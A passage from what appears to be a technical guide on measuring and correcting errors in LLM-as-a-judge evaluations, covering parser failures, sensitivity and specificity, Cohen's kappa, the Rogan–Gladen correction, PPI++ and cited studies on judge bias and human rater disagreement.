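The program sent 200 requests, received 197 outputs and parsed 178 verdicts, but scored 200 items. It marked the 22 items without a parsed verdict as "fail" by default. Three of those requests had timed out. The stored outputs show why the other 19 didn't parse: the judge reached its length limit in 11, put its JSON inside code-formatting marks in 5 and refused to answer in 3.

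One of the planted wrong answers has also passed. In its raw output, the judge had written "false" in quotation marks, and the parser had read this as true. A search of the stored outputs finds five more verdicts with the same fault. The team then makes these corrections:

| Step | Pass | Fail | No verdict | Pass rate among verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 112 | 88 | 0 | 56.0% |
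| Remove the 22 fallback scores | 112 | 66 | 22 | 62.9% |
| Read the six quoted "false" verdicts correctly | 106 | 72 | 22 | 59.6% |
| Remove the formatting marks from five outputs | 110 | 73 | 17 | 60.1% |
| Rerun 11 cut-off outputs with a higher limit and three timeouts | 121 | 76 | 3 | 61.4% |
| Take out the 12 planted cases | 116 | 69 | 3 | 62.7% |
| Grade the three refused answers by hand | 118 | 70 | 0 | 62.8% |

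After the repairs, all the planted cases get the expected grade. Five pass and seven fail, including the empty answer and the impossible case. Before the last step, 3 of 188 verdicts (1.6%) are still missing. That is above Ayyagari's limit, and grading three answers by hand takes only a few minutes.

The corrected score is 118/188 (62.8%), almost seven points above the original report. If the team had dropped the 22 unreadable items, it would have reported 62.9% and been nearly right by accident. The six false passes would have stayed in the results, and the same parser could have produced a much larger error on the next model, depending on how often the judge put "false" in quotation marks.

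## Measuring and correcting the grading error that remains

After the repairs, the team in the last example knows that the program records the judge's verdicts correctly, but not how many of those verdicts are wrong. The team can't learn this from planted cases, so people have to grade a sample of the real answers.

### Grading a sample by hand

The evaluator should draw the sample at random from the answers the judge graded. The human graders should apply the same criteria as the judge and shouldn't see its verdicts, which might sway them.

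Suppose a judge passes 70% of a benchmark's 5,000 answers. People grade a random 300 of them and find 200 good and 100 bad:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Bad answers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

Every checked answer has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it is good and whether the judge passes it. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 190/200 = 0.95. *Specificity* is the share of bad answers that the judge fails, here 80/100 = 0.80.

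An evaluator who wants to see more bad answers might check 150 passes and 150 fails instead. This design is reasonable, but the sample has a larger share of fails than the benchmark does. Unless the evaluator first weighted the passes back to 70% and the fails to 30%, the sensitivity on this benchmark would appear to be 0.89 and the specificity 0.90.

### Why high agreement can mean little

The judge in the table agrees with the people on 270 of 300 answers, or 90%. Whether that is a good result depends on the proportion of good and bad answers. On a benchmark where 95% of the answers are good, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 95% of the time. The judge in the table, which passes 95% of good answers and catches 80% of bad ones, would agree only 94.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80).

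*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. In the table, the judge passes 70% and the people pass 66.7%, so chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.333 = 0.567. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.567) / (1 − 0.567) = 0.77. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

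In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, a judge matched the reference labels for factual accuracy on 87% of 100 chatbot conversations. Chance alone would have given about 64% agreement, so the judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower, at 0.642.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge in the table would have a kappa of only 0.55 on the benchmark where 95% of answers are good. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends choosing judges by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. For this judge, *J* is 0.75 on both benchmarks.

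If a judge has the same error rates on two models' answers, the measured difference between their pass rates is the true difference multiplied by *J*. With a *J* of 0.75, a 10-point lead looks like 7.5 points. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. They picked the judge that was best at ranking models 75.2% of the time when they chose by balanced accuracy, which puts judges in the same order as *J*, and 67.5% of the time when they chose by plain accuracy.

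They also describe two real judges tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B was more accurate (90% against 85%), but they consider A the better judge because it had the higher *J* (0.61 against 0.49).

The case for A is weaker than it looks, because A flags more responses and its results therefore vary more from sample to sample. By the usual formula, both judges would need almost the same number of responses to detect a given difference. If the true violation rate is 8.3%, A's uncorrected rate would be 19.6% and B's would be 11.6%, so B is the better choice for someone who publishes uncorrected rates.

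### Correcting the pass rate

The judge's passes include good answers that it rightly passes and bad answers that it wrongly passes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate then gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

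In the example, this gives (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 66.7%, which matches the 200 good answers out of 300.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for language-model judges and shows that an uncorrected judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. With the judge in the example, a model whose true rate is 50% would score 57.5%, and one whose true rate is 90% would score 87.5%. The two errors cancel out at a true rate of 80%.

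*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a study of peer review, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether two reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and it states that it assumed the rates were the same throughout.

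When the thing being counted is rare, a few grading errors can change the corrected figure a lot. Suppose GPT-5.4 had called 5% of some large set of pairs similar. With 3 errors on 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. With 1 error it would be 4.6%, and with 6 it would be negative, which is impossible. The study therefore recalculated each result 10,000 times with resampled papers and resampled error rates, and took its interval from the spread of the recalculated results. It resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent.

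### How many answers to check

A judge can still make errors even if a sample of its grades contains none. If it grades a share *e* of all answers wrongly, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 1%, so a sample of 300 with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of about 1%, or about 50 wrong grades among 5,000.

| Answers checked, no errors found | Error rate still possible (95% confidence) |
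|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The limit is much looser for specificity when bad answers are rare. If only 15 of the 300 answers are bad and the judge correctly fails all 15, it could still be passing 18% of bad answers in general.

A corrected pass rate needs an interval that covers the uncertainty in both the judge's results and the human sample. Lee and colleagues use this formula, with small adjustments for small samples:

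margin = (1.96 / *J*) × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ]

Here *p* is the observed rate on *n* answers, *θ* the corrected rate, *q*₀ the specificity measured on *m*₀ bad answers, and *q*₁ the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ good ones. In the example, the two terms for the human sample make up 87% of the sum under the root. Having the judge grade another 5,000 answers would therefore hardly help.

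There is an alternative, PPI++, a form of *prediction-powered inference*. It starts from the people's pass rate on the sample and adjusts it:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight *λ* is larger when the judge's verdicts predict the people's grades well. With a useless judge it falls to zero, leaving just the human grades. For the example, the methods compare roughly as follows:

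| Estimate | Pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 70.0% | ±1.3 points |
| 300 human grades, no judge | 66.7% | ±5.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 66.7% | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | 66.7% | ±3.5 points |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest margin of error, but its range excludes the correct answer. Even with 5,000 judge verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen correction is only slightly more precise than using the 300 human grades alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for pass/fail verdicts.

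In an example from Lee and colleagues, checking about 200 answers brings the full width of the interval below 10 points for a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. But the observed rate in that example is 30% and the corrected rate is exactly 0, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. With an observed rate of 70%, the same judge would need about 540 checked answers, half good and half bad, for the same width. Lee and colleagues also suggest a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, then checking more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

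### Equal scores from unequal models

Suppose the judge in the example also marks 70% of a second model's answers correct, but this model's wrong answers are more fluent, so the judge's specificity for them is only 0.70. The second model's corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 61.5%, about five points below the first model's 66.7%. Applying the first model's error rates to both would give each model 66.7%.

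Reusing one set of error rates is tempting because it halves the human work. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays valid on a new set of answers if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. (PPI++ has no such guarantee and generally needs human grades for each model.) Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that condition fails. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was truly 4.8 points better at biology. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

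| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were barely better than guessing. The correction divides by *J*, so a *J* of 0.1 multiplies any mismatch in the error rates by ten. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate was three times too large.

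Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check can provide a reason not to share error rates between models, but it can't prove that sharing them is safe. Although the difference in *J* was compatible with zero in mathematics, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler also recommends publishing the sensitivity, specificity and *J* with their intervals, and making weaker claims when *J* is low instead of looking for a method that gives a clearer result.

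### Estimating the judge's bias and the models' quality together

Sensitivity and specificity suit pass/fail verdicts. For scores on a scale, the UK's AI Security Institute has a more general method, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) set out in *Skewed Score*. It puts the people's scores and the judge's scores into one statistical model, a regression with roughly this form:

score level = overall average + grader effect + model effect + grader–model effect

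Suppose people give model A an average of 7.0 and model B 6.0, while the judge gives them 6.5 and 4.5. The judge is one point stricter on average, which is the grader effect. But it scores A only half a point lower than people do and B one and a half points lower, which doubles A's lead. The grader–model effect captures this uneven strictness, which corresponds to the unequal error rates in Fiedler's study. It would also capture a judge's bias towards models from its own family.

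The regression places each answer on a hidden continuous scale and estimates where graders draw the line between neighbouring scores, so it doesn't assume that a 6 is exactly one unit better than a 5. It gives a range of plausible values for each effect. It can also include the length of an answer, to test whether the judge rewards long ones, or the question, to see which questions graders disagree on most. With several people and several judges, it can estimate each grader's leniency as well as the average gap between the two groups.

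Dubois and colleagues follow a fictional researcher, Florence, who has 100 answers scored from 1 to 10. In one example, a standard measure of agreement among graders is below zero, which suggests that they hardly agree. Agreement rises substantially once the regression removes each grader's average leniency. Most of the disagreement therefore came from constant differences in leniency, which an evaluator can correct, rather than from random noise.

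All of Florence's data are simulated, so the examples show what the method can detect but not how biased real judges are. The method also requires human scores for each model's answers, as does estimating separate error rates.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared judges with expert grades on real answers. They tested five models with five ways of setting up the judge:

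- a single prompt with the whole rubric
- a rubric that a model had rewritten in more detail
- a separate call for each item on an expert's list
- a rubric that a model had split into weighted criteria
- a prompt that an optimizer had tuned on synthetic examples

The four benchmarks were 235 student essays, 48 biology answers, 596 responses to harmful requests, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows the average error with GPT-4.1 as the judge, scaled to make different rubrics comparable. The "split" column uses the expert's list for the biology and DNA benchmarks, and the weighted criteria for the essays and harmful requests.

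| Benchmark | Single rubric | Rewritten | Split | Optimized | Non-expert people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 | 0.159 |
| Biology | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.187 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 | Not tested |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. It beat their older or smaller baseline judges by 9 to 25 percentage points. On biology, though, three of the five models did better with the expert's list, including both smaller GPT models.

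Some of the bad results look like the product of broken pipelines. On the DNA records, four models had the same error of 0.188 with the optimized prompt, and their test statistics agree to four decimals. This is very unlikely unless the models returned nearly identical scores, perhaps the same score for every record. On harmful requests, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with the rewritten rubric. Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimizer overfitted to its synthetic examples and that rewriting added noise, but replacing unreadable output with a fallback value could produce the same pattern. Checking the raw outputs would show which explanation is right.

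In the study's small comparison with non-experts, three administrative assistants graded 47 essays and three research assistants graded the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on biology, which was not. GPT-4.1 also cost less than a thousandth as much. The study doesn't include reasoning models. It also reports average error, which can't be used to correct a pass rate because that requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

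### When people disagree or change their minds

All these methods treat the human grades as correct, so they estimate the pass rate that people would report, including their mistakes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are good and the judge is perfect, but people mislabel 5% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. They will label 140 answers bad, of which 45 are actually good. The judge fails only the other 95, so its specificity appears to be 68%. The correction then changes the judge's accurate pass rate of 90% to 86%, the rate people would have reported.

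Lee and colleagues say they assume that people agree on the labels or have a procedure for settling disagreements. Many studies can't check this assumption. For example, the 534 labels that Biskupski and Kleber used to test 37 models came from one person. Rao and Callison-Burch did have 50 of their conversations labelled a second time, and the average kappa between the two sets was 0.69. Their judge's 0.642 on factual accuracy looks less poor by comparison, though the 0.69 is an average over six criteria.

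People also change their standards as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners using a tool that builds automatic checks from a person's criteria and grades. The task was to extract well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. While grading, participants redefined their criteria and added new ones, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Several wanted to change earlier grades. One said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

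Drift in the human graders' standards makes it harder to measure a judge, because the early and late grades in a sample may follow different rules. The evaluator can reduce drift by having the graders work through a practice batch and settle the rubric before they grade the real sample. Having them regrade a few early answers at the end would show whether their standards still changed.

Even when careful people use a fixed rubric, an answer may have more than one defensible grade. For example, a grader might find both "met" and "not met" reasonable for the borderline planted answer about boiling water. If the form allows only one grade, the person may pick "met" and the judge "not met", and the comparison counts this as an error although neither is clearly wrong.

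*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting graders select every reasonable option. In the paper's simulations, a single human rating per item gave a different decision from the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item helped more than any other change tested. Adding a "maybe" option, for cases where both answers are reasonable, made one rating about as useful as three without it.

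The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the work to 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the usual single-answer comparison performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings. The loss will be small where most answers have one clear grade.

An evaluator can report this kind of doubt as a range, much like the one for unreadable verdicts. If people call 185 of 300 answers good, 85 bad and 30 defensible either way, the pass rate is between 61.7% and 71.7%, depending on how the rubric treats the 30. A clearer rubric might narrow that range, but checking more answers won't.
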